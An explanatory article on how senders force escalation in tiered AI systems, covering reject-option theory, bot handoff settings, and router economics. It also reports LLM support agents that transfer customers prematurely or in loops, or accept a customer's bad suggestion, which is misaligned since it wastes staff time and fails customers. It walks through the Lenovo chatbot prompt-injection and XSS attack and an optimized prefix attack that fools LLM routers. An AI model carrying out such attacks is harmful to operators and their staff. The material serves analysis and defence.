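# Adversarial use of out-of-distribution inputs to trigger escalation in tiered AI systems

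## How tiered AI systems decide when to pass a request on

A tiered AI system sends every request first to a cheap bot or a small model, and passes whatever that tier cannot handle to a stronger model or a person. Escalation means passing a request to a tier that costs more, is more capable or has more privileges. Support lines and many services that run on large language models (LLMs) work this way because most requests are easy and the upper tiers are expensive. The system escalates based on an automatic guess about which requests the cheap tier will get wrong, and senders can exploit that guess. One way is to send an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the data engineers used to train the system or set its thresholds. Forced escalation occurs when a sender deliberately causes an escalation that the request does not need.

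For example, a customer might write to a parcel company that the tracking page lists her parcel as delivered, but the drop-off photo shows a stranger's front door. The first tier is a bot built around a classifier, a model that sorts each message into one of a few known types, such as "track a parcel" or "report a loss". The classifier gives each type a probability, and the highest serves as its confidence. For this message, it gives "report a loss" 0.55 and "track a parcel" 0.40. The company has set the bot to answer only when confidence is above 0.80, so the bot passes the message to the second tier, an LLM.

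The LLM works out what probably happened, but it isn't authorized to approve a refund, so it passes the case to an employee. Escalation from an automated tier to a person is called a handoff. If nobody is on shift, the system uses a fallback, a preset action for requests that a tier cannot or will not handle, such as opening a ticket for the morning. Researchers use "deferral" for any system's decision to let another model or a person answer instead.

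### What sets off an escalation

The system escalated the parcel message because of low confidence. Another common signal is a score for predicted difficulty, which usually comes from a router, a component that reads a request and picks a model for it before any model answers. The choice is typically between a weak model, which is cheaper and less capable, and a strong model, which is more expensive and more capable. The routers in *RouteLLM* (2024) learned from data on human preferences. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a router as estimating the probability that the strong model would do better than the weak one on a given query, and picking the strong model when the estimate reaches a threshold. In a cascade, the weak model answers first, and the system calls the strong model only if that answer looks uncertain.

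The remaining signals are closer to plain rules. A support bot may count failed turns (messages it could not match to anything) and hand over after two or three in a row. A safety classifier checks requests or outputs for dangerous content, and its flag can block a request, send it to a person or switch the conversation to a weaker model. A harmless input that sets off the flag is a false positive. The customer can also ask for a person.

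The operator wants to escalate a request only when a higher tier would do enough better to justify its price. The router's estimate comes fairly close to measuring this. The other signals are proxies, and a sender who can produce one of them can trigger escalation.

### Chow's reject rule

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces the theory behind the confidence signal to two papers by C.-K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970, on when a classifier should decline to classify. In a tiered system, declining means passing the input on.

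The rule compares two expected costs. If the classifier's best guess has probability p of being right, answering costs the operator (1 − p) times the cost of an error. Passing on costs a fixed amount whatever the input is. Dividing both by the cost of an error leaves a single number, c, which is the cost of passing on relative to the cost of an error. The rule is then:

**pass the input on when 1 − p > c**

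At equality, the two choices have the same expected loss. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states the rule for any number of classes and assumes that c is below 0.5. With two classes, a coin toss is wrong half the time, so declining to answer would be worse than guessing if its loss were more than half that of an error.

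Suppose a wrong answer costs the parcel company $10 in repeat contacts and lost goodwill, and passing a message on costs $2. Then c is 0.2, which gives the 0.80 threshold. For the message about the stranger's door, p is 0.55, so answering has an expected cost of 0.45 × $10 = $4.50, and passing it on for $2 is cheaper. The message "where is my parcel" might get p = 0.95. The bot should answer that one, because the expected cost is only $0.50.

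Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that, with c at 0.2, it makes no difference whether the true probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. Anything over 0.80 leads to the same decision. Scores below 0.80 are also all treated alike, so a sender trying to abuse the system only has to confuse the model enough to bring the score below that threshold, and doesn't pay the $2.

The rule assumes that passing an input on has a fixed cost, as though the next tier always did equally well, and this assumption often fails. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine people and models, calls the fixed-cost version learning to reject. In learning to defer, the system also takes account of how good the human is. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) analyses a version in which the best policy passes an input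 on when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. In the parcel company example, if employees get one case in ten wrong, passing a case on costs $2 plus 0.1 × $10, or $3, and the threshold should drop to 0.70. Keyboard mashing is the extreme case because it has no right answer at any tier. Passing it on gains nothing, but the fixed-cost rule still does so whenever confidence is low.

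The other assumption is that the confidence scores are the true probabilities, in which case Chow's rule is optimal. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) warn that the rule is not appropriate when the scores are estimated from data, as they nearly always are in practice. They prefer to set the threshold using the classifier's measured true and false positive rates. A weaker requirement is that the scores be calibrated. In Verma and Nalisnick's example, an expert whom the system rates as 70% likely to be right should be right in about 70 cases out of 100.

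A router can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell which requests to escalate. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, imagine a weak model that is right 90% of the time, a strong one that is right 99% of the time, and a router that cannot tell requests apart. The router predicts 0.90 for every request and is perfectly calibrated. But it cannot identify the one request in ten that the weak model will get wrong, so it has to send about 89% of traffic to the strong model to reach 98% accuracy. The savings depend on discrimination, the ability to separate easy requests from hard ones, and deceptive inputs attack that ability.

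### Setting a threshold on ordinary traffic

Chow's rule derives a threshold from costs. Many operators start from a budget instead: the support team can take 500 cases a day, say, or the company will pay for the strong model on 5% of requests. Hendrickx and colleagues describe the usual procedure. An engineer ranks a set of past requests by confidence and puts the threshold where the desired share of the least confident ones falls below it. With 10,000 past requests and a target of 5%, the threshold sits just above the confidence of the 500th from the bottom. The share of ordinary requests that a threshold was set to pass on is its calibrated escalation rate. (The word "calibrated" refers here to the share of requests and has no bearing on whether the probabilities are accurate.)

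A low rate is worth a lot of money. Elbakoury and colleagues use a hypothetical price list, typical of September 2026, in which the strongest model costs about 25 times as much as the cheapest. If a request to the weak model costs 1 unit and a request to the strong model costs 25, and a share φ of requests goes to the strong model, the average cost per request is

25φ + (1 − φ)

At φ = 5% that comes to 2.2 units, about 11.4 times less than sending everything to the strong model.

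The 5%, though, describes only the old requests. Zhang and colleagues looked for the threshold at which each of four routers would send exactly half of a dataset to the strong model. For a router built on a small language model, that threshold was 0.11 on a set of open-ended questions, 0.20 on multiple-choice questions across many subjects and 0.34 on school mathematics problems. If an operator had tuned that router on the open-ended questions and then received the mathematics problems, it would have sent well over half of them to the strong model. For another router, which compares each query with similar past ones, the threshold was about 0.22 on every dataset. That router may be steadier, or its scores may just be close together.

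Those datasets contained no deliberate attempts to fool the system. Ordinary change over time can also make confidence signals unreliable. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) tested rules that act only on confident predictions and found that they worked well when the problem was sparse data. But on film ratings split by date, a confidence signal based on how many past ratings the system had seen was no better than abstaining at random, judged by how often a stricter threshold made the accepted predictions worse.

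Deliberately chosen inputs are worse than drift because their effect has no natural limit. Suppose 10% of requests come from someone who has found a kind of input that always falls below the threshold, while the rest still escalate at 5%. Out of 10,000 requests, 1,000 forced ones and 450 ordinary ones now escalate, or 14.5% in all, and the average cost rises from 2.2 units to about 4.5. If such senders made up all the traffic, every request would escalate even though the threshold was working as designed.

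Forced requests may also be long, which raises their cost because providers charge by the token (a word or piece of a word). Elbakoury and colleagues calculate that if the 2% of requests that reach the strong model use 100 times as many tokens as the rest, the saving shrinks from almost 17-fold to less than 1.5-fold.

In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) express the operator's intention as a policy, for instance that the strong model may handle at most a fraction ε of requests. They note that operators tune the router to keep to such a ratio for an expected workload, and they define an attack as any set of inputs for which the router breaks the policy. Some statistical methods have a proven error rate, but only under certain assumptions. The guarantees that Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive assume exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the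 examples is equally probable. An attacker who studies the system and then picks an input to suit it breaks that assumption.

An operator could still hold the rate at 5% by lowering the threshold until only 500 requests a day are passed on. Hendrickx and colleagues mention thresholds that adjust themselves, for data streams in which the rejection rate cannot be fixed beforehand. A hard cap limits the bill, but if the 1,000 forced requests have the lowest confidence scores, they take all 500 places and no customer with a difficult problem reaches the next tier.

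### Four inputs with the same low score

A confidence score reduces an input to one number, and at least four quite different things can make that number low. At the parcel company they might be:

- **Nonsense input**, which carries no request at all: random typing, or a voice call of pure static.
- **An out-of-scope request**, meaningful but nothing the system was built to serve, such as a question about income tax.
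- **A rare but valid request**, such as an executor asking how to redirect parcels addressed to someone who has died.
- **An ordinary request disguised to look hard**: "where is my parcel", with extra text around it that raises the difficulty score.

The standard theory distinguishes two kinds of uncertain input. Hendrickx and colleagues use the term ambiguity rejection when an input falls in a region that the model has learned poorly or where the classes overlap, and novelty rejection when the input is too unlike anything in the training data. Some methods can report which of the two occurred. The two-class method of Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, for example, labels an input ambiguous if both classes are plausible and novel if neither is.

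That helps only partly, because the executor's question and the random typing are both novel. Hendrickx and colleagues' list of reasons why an input may differ from the training data includes examples built to mislead the classifier, broken sensors, and situations that the training set happened not to cover. Disguised requests can also pass a novelty check undetected, since Zhang and colleagues found that the text attackers add is often close in meaning to genuine complex queries.

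Nonsense does not reliably produce a low confidence score. Most everyday classifiers learn only the boundaries between classes. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that such a model has no information about how common an input is, so it cannot detect strange inputs on its own. Random typing may fall far from every boundary, and the bot may then classify it with high confidence as a request to change an address.

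Mistakes on rare but valid requests are probably the most worrying, because the senders may have no other way to get an answer. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of a difficulty estimator trained mostly on the majority's language, which is more likely to misjudge queries in minority languages even though its average performance can still look acceptable. A filter that rejected everything unusual would reject these people's requests along with the pranksters'. Deciding what to do with each kind of input is a separate problem that the score does not solve.

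### What senders want

The simplest aim is to get better service for oneself, which Shafran and colleagues describe as arbitrage. An application charges X dollars per query, less than the Y dollars the strong model would cost directly. It can do this because its router sends most queries to a weak model. A user who gets every query sent to the strong model therefore saves Y − X dollars per query. This user has a reason to alter the queries only lightly, since added text that spoiled the answer would defeat the purpose.

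Other attackers want to raise the operator's costs and don't care what answer comes back. *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026), a paper on cascades, expresses this aim mathematically as finding the altered input, within a set distance of the original, that makes the whole system most expensive to run. An attacker can also profit from the extra spending. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) consider a system that pays experts per query, where an attacker steers cases to a business partner and they share the fees.

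Montreuil and colleagues also discuss attacks that overload the experts. When the experts are people, the harm is delays for everyone in the queue rather than a large bill, because a company can often buy more computing within minutes but cannot hire and train staff that fast.

The fourth aim is to harm a third party. In two of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues classify, the adversary intercepts other people's harmless queries and adds text to them. One attack sends simple queries to the strong model, at someone else's expense. The other sends complex queries to the weak model, so the user gets a poorer answer and may never find out why. Planting text that sets off a safety classifier in someone else's session also falls into this category.

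Many people who confuse a bot on purpose have no such plan and only want help. A customer whose problem fits none of the bot's categories, and who cannot find a way to ask for a person, may type gibberish until the bot has failed enough times to transfer her to one. If her problem did need a person, this is not forced escalation, although the company's log will show the same gibberish that a prankster would have left.

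## Customer-service bots that hand over to a person after failed attempts

Customers can reach a person by typing gibberish into many intent-based bots, an older design that is still common. The parcel company's first tier is one of these bots. An intent is one thing a customer might want done, such as tracking a parcel. Developers list the intents in advance and collect example messages for each to train the classifier.

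### From a message to a handoff

Rasa makes a framework for building these bots. Rasa's *Fallback and Human Handoff* describes a procedure for messages that the bot can't place:

1. The classifier scores the message against every intent. If no score reaches the threshold (0.7 in Rasa's example), the bot shows the customer its best guess and asks whether it is right.
2. If she says no, the bot asks her to rephrase.
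3. The classifier scores the new message. If the score is low again, the bot offers another guess.
4. If she rejects that guess too, the bot carries out a final fallback action.

The final action can be a handoff, but only if a developer has set one up. By default, the bot apologizes, resets the conversation to its state before the failed exchange, and waits, so a customer who tries again starts from step 1.

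Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building bots, includes a handoff step by default. Each bot has a set of topics, each covering one kind of request. According to Microsoft's *Work with system topics*, a bot that can't match a message to a topic asks the customer up to twice to rephrase, then moves her to a topic called Escalate, which starts the transfer. A customer who asks to "talk to a human" goes straight to Escalate. The transfer works only if the company has connected the bot to its contact-center software. The outcome can also depend on the channel, since bots in Microsoft Teams have no default fallback topic, according to Microsoft's *Configure the system fallback topic*.

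Google Cloud's *State handlers* says that Dialogflow CX records a "no-match" event when a message fits none of the available intents. Developers can set a different response for each of the first six failures, and any of these responses can transfer the customer to a person. The default confidence threshold is 0.3, according to Google Cloud, which isn't directly comparable with Rasa's 0.7 because scores from different classifiers aren't on the same scale. Unless the developer handles long messages separately, Dialogflow CX also treats any message over 256 characters as a no-match when matching ordinary intents, so a customer's detailed explanation of her problem may count as a failed attempt.

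If a customer's problem fits none of a bot's intents, the bot will probably fail however she rephrases it, so a run of failures is a reasonable sign that she needs a person. This also makes handoffs more common than they would be if failures were independent. In that case, a bot that failed on one ordinary message in ten would fail three times in a row for only one customer in a thousand. Three short messages of random typing can produce the same run of failures.

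### When a language model makes the decision

In many newer systems, an LLM conducts the whole conversation. It can call functions, known as tools, to look up an order, issue a refund, or transfer the customer to a person, among other things. The developer writes a policy in ordinary language for when to transfer a customer, and the model judges whether the case meets it.

*τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark built on simulated support conversations, includes a policy for transferring a phone company's customers to a person. The model must transfer the customer "if and only if" it can't handle the request with the actions available to it, and it should try its best to solve the problem first. The rule has no threshold or failure count, so someone who types random keys can't trigger a transfer by reaching a limit, and the model may keep asking what they mean.

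But the sender can now argue with the decision. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) lists "premature or looping human transfer" among the failures of LLM support agents. The category covers agents that transfer a customer whose request they could have completed or refused, and agents that trap a customer by calling the transfer tool repeatedly. In one example, a shopper wants a price difference handled through a gift card instead of PayPal. The agent explains that the exchange has already gone through and can't be changed, but transfers the shopper to a person anyway.

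There is better evidence that customers can talk these agents into other mistakes. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *XYEval*, gave the simulated customers in τ²-bench a wrong idea about how to solve their problem, such as that upgrading to business class would fix everything. The customers offered the idea as a suggestion and had instructions to drop it if the agent disagreed. Average scores still fell for all five models tested, for example from 89.2 to 79.2 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 85.6 to 53.8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The scores measure task completion, not how often customers could get transferred to a person, but an agent that accepts bad advice about a flight upgrade may well accept a bad reason for a transfer.

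An LLM may be able to judge handoffs despite these mistakes. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports that one agent's handoff decisions had over 90% precision (the share of its handoffs that were right) and over 90% recall (the share of necessary handoffs that it made).

### Recognizing requests the bot can't serve

Both kinds of bot need to notice when a request is out of scope. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test of this, now known as CLINC150, that researchers still use. Crowd workers wrote its 23,700 short queries, of which 22,500 belong to one of 150 intents in ten domains, such as banking and travel, and 1,200 belong to none. Each intent has 100 training examples, about as many as a team on a small budget could collect.

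The out-of-scope queries resemble the others in style. One is "how are my sports teams doing", which a customer could reasonably ask a general assistant. Such queries were hard to produce. When workers received prompts meant to elicit them, only about 69% of what they wrote was out of scope.

BERT, an early language model, was the best classifier for ordinary requests, assigning 96.9% of in-scope queries to the right intent. But when Larson and colleagues trained it to treat "out of scope" as a 151st intent, it caught only 40.3% of the out-of-scope queries. With a confidence threshold instead, it caught 52.3%. Rasa's software had the highest out-of-scope recall in the study, 66%, after training on 250 out-of-scope examples instead of 100. With a confidence threshold, Rasa's recall fell from 31.2% to 1% when it had half as many training examples per intent.

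Larson and colleagues prioritized recall over precision, reasoning that a missed out-of-scope query gets a completely wrong answer, while a false alarm only makes the bot ask again or explain what it can do. That is reasonable as long as asking again has no further consequences. But if the bot counts failed attempts, each false alarm also moves an ordinary customer one step closer to a handoff she doesn't need.

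*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trade-off in a deployed dialogue system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. A small classifier first guesses the customer's intent. When an uncertainty score is too high, an LLM either picks one of the classifier's top three intents or declares the message out of scope. In a test on 6,492 real customer messages, when the LLM, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reviewed every message, it caught 40.3% of the out-of-scope ones as supplied and 69.8% after further training on the task. Precision stayed at about 51%, so the system could have handled roughly half the messages the LLM called out of scope.

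High recall on out-of-scope messages is easy to get if precision and in-scope accuracy don't matter. Zaera and colleagues also compared methods on messages to an online gaming company's chatbot, where about 68% of the test messages were out of scope. An earlier method caught 95% of those but got only 41% of the in-scope messages right. Theirs caught 75% of the out-of-scope messages and got 56% of the in-scope ones right, so both methods would often fail customers with ordinary questions.

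Larger language models are much better at detecting out-of-scope queries. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the list of CLINC150 intents and no training examples, and it caught 85.6% of out-of-scope queries. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, caught 58.1% after being trained on the dataset. Claude's median response time was 981 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 for RoBERTa, and it cost about 25 cents per thousand messages at list price.

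Claude also rejected more valid requests than RoBERTa. The recall and F1 scores (F1 combines precision and recall) imply that Claude wrongly called about 160 of the 4,500 in-scope queries (3.5%) out of scope, while RoBERTa did so with about 11 (0.2%). For a company that pays for each handoff, Claude could be more expensive even though it is the better detector, depending on how many out-of-scope requests the bot receives and what it does with them.

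A bot may not need a large model to detect out-of-scope messages. In *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection*, Xu, Kang and Lü (2026) put a gate with only 22 million parameters in front of the classifier. The gate converts each training message into a point in space, finds clusters of points for each intent, draws a boundary around every cluster and rejects any new message that falls outside all of them. Ordinary classifiers have no such check.

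Xu and colleagues treated some of CLINC150's intents as unknown. The gate's F1 score on out-of-scope messages was 95.0 when the bot knew a quarter of the intents and 87.1 when it knew three quarters. A bot with more intents has less space between them, so out-of-scope messages are harder to detect. LLMs appear to have similar trouble. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) found that every LLM it tested detected out-of-scope messages better when it had fewer intents to choose from. With three quarters of the intents known, Xu and colleagues' complete system scored 66.3 at recognizing those intents, while the best rival scored 89.0.

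None of these experiments included users who wanted the bot to fail. CLINC150's out-of-scope queries are sensible questions that the bot wasn't built to answer, and a detector that catches 86% of them might catch nearly all random typing or very little of it.

### Why nonsense reaches a person on one line and loops on another

How a bot responds to a caller who mumbles or presses random keys depends largely on how its developer chose to handle repeated failure. Deutsche Telekom's *How to Handle Unexpected User Input With AI Studio Fallbacks* (2024), a tutorial for a bot-building product from Vonage, recommends counting the bad inputs. After the first, the bot explains the problem and asks again. After the second, it connects the caller to a support team, so mumbling twice is enough to get transferred.

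Other bots have no automatic handover. Genesys' contact-center software, which can run Google's bots, used to stop them after three identical replies. Genesys' *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX no match behavior* explains that the company removed this limit because it caused problems for some customers' bots. Now the same reply may repeat indefinitely unless the developer sets a limit in Google's software. In NICE's contact-center product, too, the developer has to add the handover to the fallback rule, as NICE's *Set Up NLU and Action Fallback* describes. The Vonage tutorial attributes endless loops mostly to cases that the developer overlooked. For most companies, that seems more plausible than a plan to trap customers.

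A bot may not register mumbling as speech. Dialogflow CX has one series of events for words that match no intent and another for input in which it recognizes no speech. A mumble that the speech recognizer turns into wrong words triggers the first series, and one that it can't turn into words triggers the second. Developers can end the two series differently. Genesys' *Configure Google Cloud Dialogflow ES intent behavior*, written for a different Google product, shows how to play a final message to callers who don't respond and then disconnect them. If a line ends the first series with a transfer to a person and the second with a disconnection, a caller who mumbles clearly enough to produce wrong words could reach a person, while a quieter caller could be disconnected.

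Gibberish that happens to get a high confidence score may also interrupt the run of failed attempts. In Rasa's two-stage procedure, a sender has to both type gibberish and reject the bot's guesses to reach the final fallback.

No one seems to have published a large study of how often nonsense gets customers through to a person on real phone lines or chat systems. The evidence that it works comes from individual stories and from vendors' documentation, which describes what the software does under given settings. No one knows how many companies use each setting.

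Background noise can make honest callers look like people who mumble on purpose. Rodrigues and Vas turned 120 CLINC150 queries into speech, added noise and ran the recordings through a speech recognizer. When the noise was as loud as the voice, the recognizer got 28.9% of the words wrong on average. The accuracy of a simple word-based classifier fell from 92.5% on clean recordings to 80%, and Claude's fell from 98.3% to 92.5%. The simple classifier therefore failed on one noisy query in five, although every query asked for something the bot could do. A company that hung up on callers its bot couldn't understand would cut off some honest people calling from noisy places.

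### Who pays when the route is open or closed

Every unnecessary handoff takes up an employee's time and makes other customers in the queue wait longer. Companies often buy support bots to cut costs and judge them by deflection, the share of contacts that never reach an employee. That gives them a reason to make it harder to reach a person, which the software allows. Microsoft lists removing the link from the fallback topic to Escalate as a change to consider, and suggests replacing it with an AI-written answer for companies that have nobody to escalate to.

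Making it hard to reach a person can also cost the company sales. *Chatbot Escalation Failure*, an internal-style note by the computer hardware seller Exxact, describes a visitor who was trying to buy equipment and asked the bot for an agent. The bot replied twice with links to common sales questions, then offered a support ticket form. No employee ever answered, and the ticket closed. The company thought it had probably lost a sale. This is an anecdote based on one ticket, as the note states, but it describes the situation in which people start trying tricks.

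Some laws now limit how far a company can block customers from reaching a person. Spain's Law 10/2025 on customer service, of December 2025, requires large companies and providers of basic services such as energy and telecoms to let customers speak to a person on request. It also sets a target of answering 95% of calls within three minutes on average, and it gave companies twelve months to adapt. In the European Union, Directive 2023/2673 covers financial services sold at a distance. If the seller uses online tools such as chatbots, buyers have a right to human intervention before they sign a contract. Member states had to apply the rules from June 2026. In the United States, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would require businesses to tell callers when they are dealing with AI and, on request, transfer them to a person in the United States.

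These rules apply only when a customer asks for a person, not when someone types random letters three times, so a bot that honored every plain request for a person could probably drop the automatic handoff after failed attempts. Fewer customers would then have a reason to type nonsense. But the change would hurt people who can't easily make the request, such as callers whose accents the speech recognizer handles badly, because the automatic handoff may be their only way to reach a person. It also wouldn't stop people who want to waste an employee's time, since they can simply ask for a person, and a detector of strange inputs won't catch that.

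### The flaw in Lenovo's chatbot

The handoff can also carry an attack to the next tier. In August 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews disclosed a flaw in Lena, a support chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on Lenovo's website, and described it in *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025). Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025) called the bot surprisingly easy to steer.

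The attack was a single message of about 400 characters, containing a request for product information and an instruction to write the answer in a form that a web browser would treat as code. The bot did so, and Lenovo's server saved the answer in the conversation history without checking it. Any browser that opened the conversation then ran the code, which sent the viewer's session cookie to a server the attacker controlled. A session cookie is the piece of data that keeps a user logged in, and whoever holds it can often act as that user without a password. Security engineers call this flaw cross-site scripting (XSS), and it is much older than LLM chatbots.

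Up to this point the attacker would have captured only his own cookie. The next step was to ask for a human agent. When the agent opened the chat to read the conversation, the code ran in the agent's browser and sent the agent's cookie instead. Cybernews warned that an attacker could use it to enter the support system under the agent's account, see active chats with other customers and possibly read past ones. The researchers thought the same flaw might allow commands to run on Lenovo's systems, but they didn't try it. Lenovo said it had fixed the problem and thanked them for reporting it before customers were harmed.

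The employee's access made the handoff valuable. A support bot usually deals with one customer at a time, while the person behind it can see many customers' records and is logged in to internal software. Companies give staff this access because they handle the cases the bot can't, so the strangest conversations reach the tier where an attacker can steal the most.

When a bot hands a customer over to a person, it usually passes on the conversation too. Rasa's guide suggests sending the transcript to the human channel, and Copilot Studio transfers all of the bot's variables by default, so the customer doesn't have to explain everything twice. But an attacker posing as a customer writes one side of the transcript and may also dictate the bot's replies. Lenovo's system treated the bot's replies as the company's own content.

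Cybernews recommends treating everything that enters or leaves a chatbot as untrusted. This means checking messages before saving them, removing or disabling code before an employee's browser displays them, and restricting which outside resources the browser may load. The site also advises giving the chatbot as few permissions as possible. That is sensible in general but would have done little to stop the theft of an agent's cookie, because the code ran with the agent's access. A better detector of odd requests wouldn't have been a reliable fix either, because the attacker reached the agent with a plain request for a person, which Lenovo would presumably want to honor.

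### Free use of support bots

Some people want to use the bot's language model for their own tasks, not to reach a person. The trade publication CIO.com described this practice in *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (April 2026). Posts on social media had shown Amazon's customer-service bot writing a short program and giving a full recipe for spaghetti bolognese, and CIO.com got similar results. A more famous example, an image that appeared to show the restaurant chain Chipotle's bot writing code, is probably not real. Chipotle said that someone had faked the image and that its bot doesn't use generative AI and can't code.

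An intent-based bot would fail to match a recipe request and ask the customer to rephrase. An LLM may answer it, even when instructed to act as a customer-service agent. Systems that combine the two designs can send the request to the LLM, the more expensive tier, because it is out of scope. In Copilot Studio, an LLM first tries to answer any message that matches no topic, and the bot asks the customer to rephrase only if the LLM produces no answer. Google Cloud's *Generative fallback* describes a similar option for Dialogflow CX. Operators can restrict the LLM's sources. Microsoft, for example, suggests turning off web search and selecting only certain company documents.

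The cost estimates come from commentators, not company accounts. Nik Kale of the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, told CIO.com that an ordinary question about an order uses 200 to 300 tokens, while a programming request uses more than 2,000. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said that off-purpose or very complex requests can account for a quarter or more of what a company spends on running the model when they make up 5 to 8% of traffic.

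The two estimates are at least consistent. In 100 sessions, 95 ordinary ones at 250 tokens use 23,750 tokens, and five programming requests at 2,000 use another 10,000. The five account for about 30% of the total, and the bill is 35% higher than if all 100 sessions were ordinary. The true gap may be smaller if Kale's figures leave out the long instructions and company documents that bots usually send the model with each message, since these add to the cost of ordinary sessions.

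Even if freeloaders account for a large percentage of a bot's model bill, they cost the company little because the bill is small. If a model cost $10 per million tokens, a 2,000-token answer would cost two cents, and a thousand freeloaders a day would cost the company $20. One needless handoff at the parcel company costs $2, as much as a hundred of those answers. The cost becomes serious if someone automates requests to run up the bill, which security specialists call a denial-of-wallet attack. CIO.com mentions that risk but reports no case of it against a support bot.

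The people CIO.com interviewed disagreed about how much this matters. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group asked why anyone would bother when ChatGPT has a free version. Kale replied that free services limit complex use, while company bots often have no limit and run more capable models. Nader Henein, an analyst at Gartner, said that most large organizations either pay a flat rate or run their own models, and he doubted that the practice would "break the bank". Under either arrangement, the extra tokens add little or nothing to the bill.

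The available defenses can all hurt real customers. A strict topic filter will block some legitimate questions. A cap on answer length will cut off some complicated answers, and a freeloader can get around it by splitting a task into smaller parts. A second model that checks each message also uses tokens and may slow replies. Kale recommends monitoring how many tokens each session uses and limiting sessions that don't resemble support conversations. *This problem might not need a solution* (2026), an opinion piece that followed the CIO.com article, suggests that the best response may be to ignore the freeloaders and concentrate on serving customers well. That is probably right for a company with ordinary traffic and a spending limit on its account.

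## Routers that choose a model before answering

A router picks a model from the wording of a request alone. The sender chooses that wording, so anyone who learns what kind of text gets a high difficulty score can make an easy request look hard. (Cascades are different, because the attacker has to lower the weak model's confidence in an answer it has already given, and switches that depend on a safety classifier respond to danger, not difficulty.)

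Shafran and colleagues tested how far senders can exploit this on the four routers from *RouteLLM*, whose code and trained parameters are public. All four rely on records of people choosing the better of two models' answers to the same query, but each computes a score from those records differently.

### How four routers score a request

The similarity router compares a new query with past ones and gives the closest matches the most weight. From the weighted votes it works out a strength for each model, much as chess ratings turn game results into strengths for players. If the strong model's strength is s and the weak model's is w, the score is

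1 / (1 + e^(w − s))

The score is 0.5 when the two models have equal strengths and rises as the strong model's lead grows. This router has no trained parameters and repeats the calculation for every query.

The matrix-factorization router represents the query and each model as a list of numbers. Training adjusts the numbers until a query's list combined with a model's list predicts how well that model will answer. The score depends on the difference between the predictions for the two models.

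The BERT classifier uses the query to estimate the probabilities that the strong model will give the better answer, that the weak model will, or that they will tie. The LLM scorer is Llama-3-8B, a small language model with extra training to grade from 1 to 5 how well the weak model would do. Zhang and colleagues describe the score as the probability of a grade below 4. If the scorer assigns a combined probability of 70% to grades 4 and 5, the score is 0.30.

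All four send the request to the strong model if the score is at least the threshold, and to the weak model otherwise.

Shafran and colleagues use "control plane", a term from computer networking, for any system that decides how several LLMs will handle a request. Control-plane integrity means that senders can't subvert those decisions through their requests. A router with this property keeps the strong model's share of requests within the operator's cap, whatever people send.

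### A prefix that works on any request

The attack adds a short string of meaningless tokens to the front of a question. The attacker finds this string with an automatic search that changes it a little at a time and keeps the changes that raise the router's score. Shafran and colleagues ran the search on the string without a question attached, so that they could reuse the same prefix for every later question.

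A prefix and a question together usually scored higher than the question alone. The prefix often scored lower once a question followed it, but the search had raised its own score so far that the combined score usually stayed above the question's. Finding a prefix took 6 to 31 minutes on average on one graphics processor, depending on the router.

For each of three benchmarks, Shafran and colleagues set each router's threshold to send about half of ordinary requests to the strong model. They used 72 open-ended questions from MT-Bench, 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They made ten prefixes for each router and tried all of them on every question. The table gives the share of requests that went to the strong model before and after a prefix was added. The number in brackets is the upgrade rate, the share of requests bound for the weak model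 that the prefix moved to the strong one.

| Router | Open-ended questions | Multiple choice | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity ranking | 81% → 100% (100%) | 43% → 94% (90%) | 52% → 99% (98%) |
| Matrix factorization | 58% → 100% (100%) | 53% → 90% (78%) | 54% → 100% (100%) |
| BERT classifier | 67% → 100% (100%) | 47% → 100% (100%) | 56% → 100% (100%) |
| LLM scorer | 57% → 88% (73%) | 53% → 98% (95%) | 53% → 97% (94%) |

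The attack was least effective against the LLM scorer on open-ended questions, where it still moved 73% of the requests that would have gone to the weak model to the strong one. None of the prefixes moved a request from the strong model to the weak one, so an attacker can add a prefix to every request without guessing which ones need it.

The gibberish did little harm to the answers. To save money, most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B as the strong model and a compressed version of Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. On the mathematics problems, where the strong model got 57% right and the weak one 33%, the attack raised the whole system's accuracy from 44–50% to 63–67%. This is higher than the strong model's 57%, perhaps because the test used only 100 problems. On the other two benchmarks, the models were closer in ability and scores barely changed. With GPT-4 as the strong model, the attack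 raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 62–68% to 85–90%.

A few replies mentioned the jumbled characters but still answered the question. Large models cope well with noisy text that confuses the small routers in front of them. This is ideal for the sender, because the prefix disrupts only the router, which is meant to save money.

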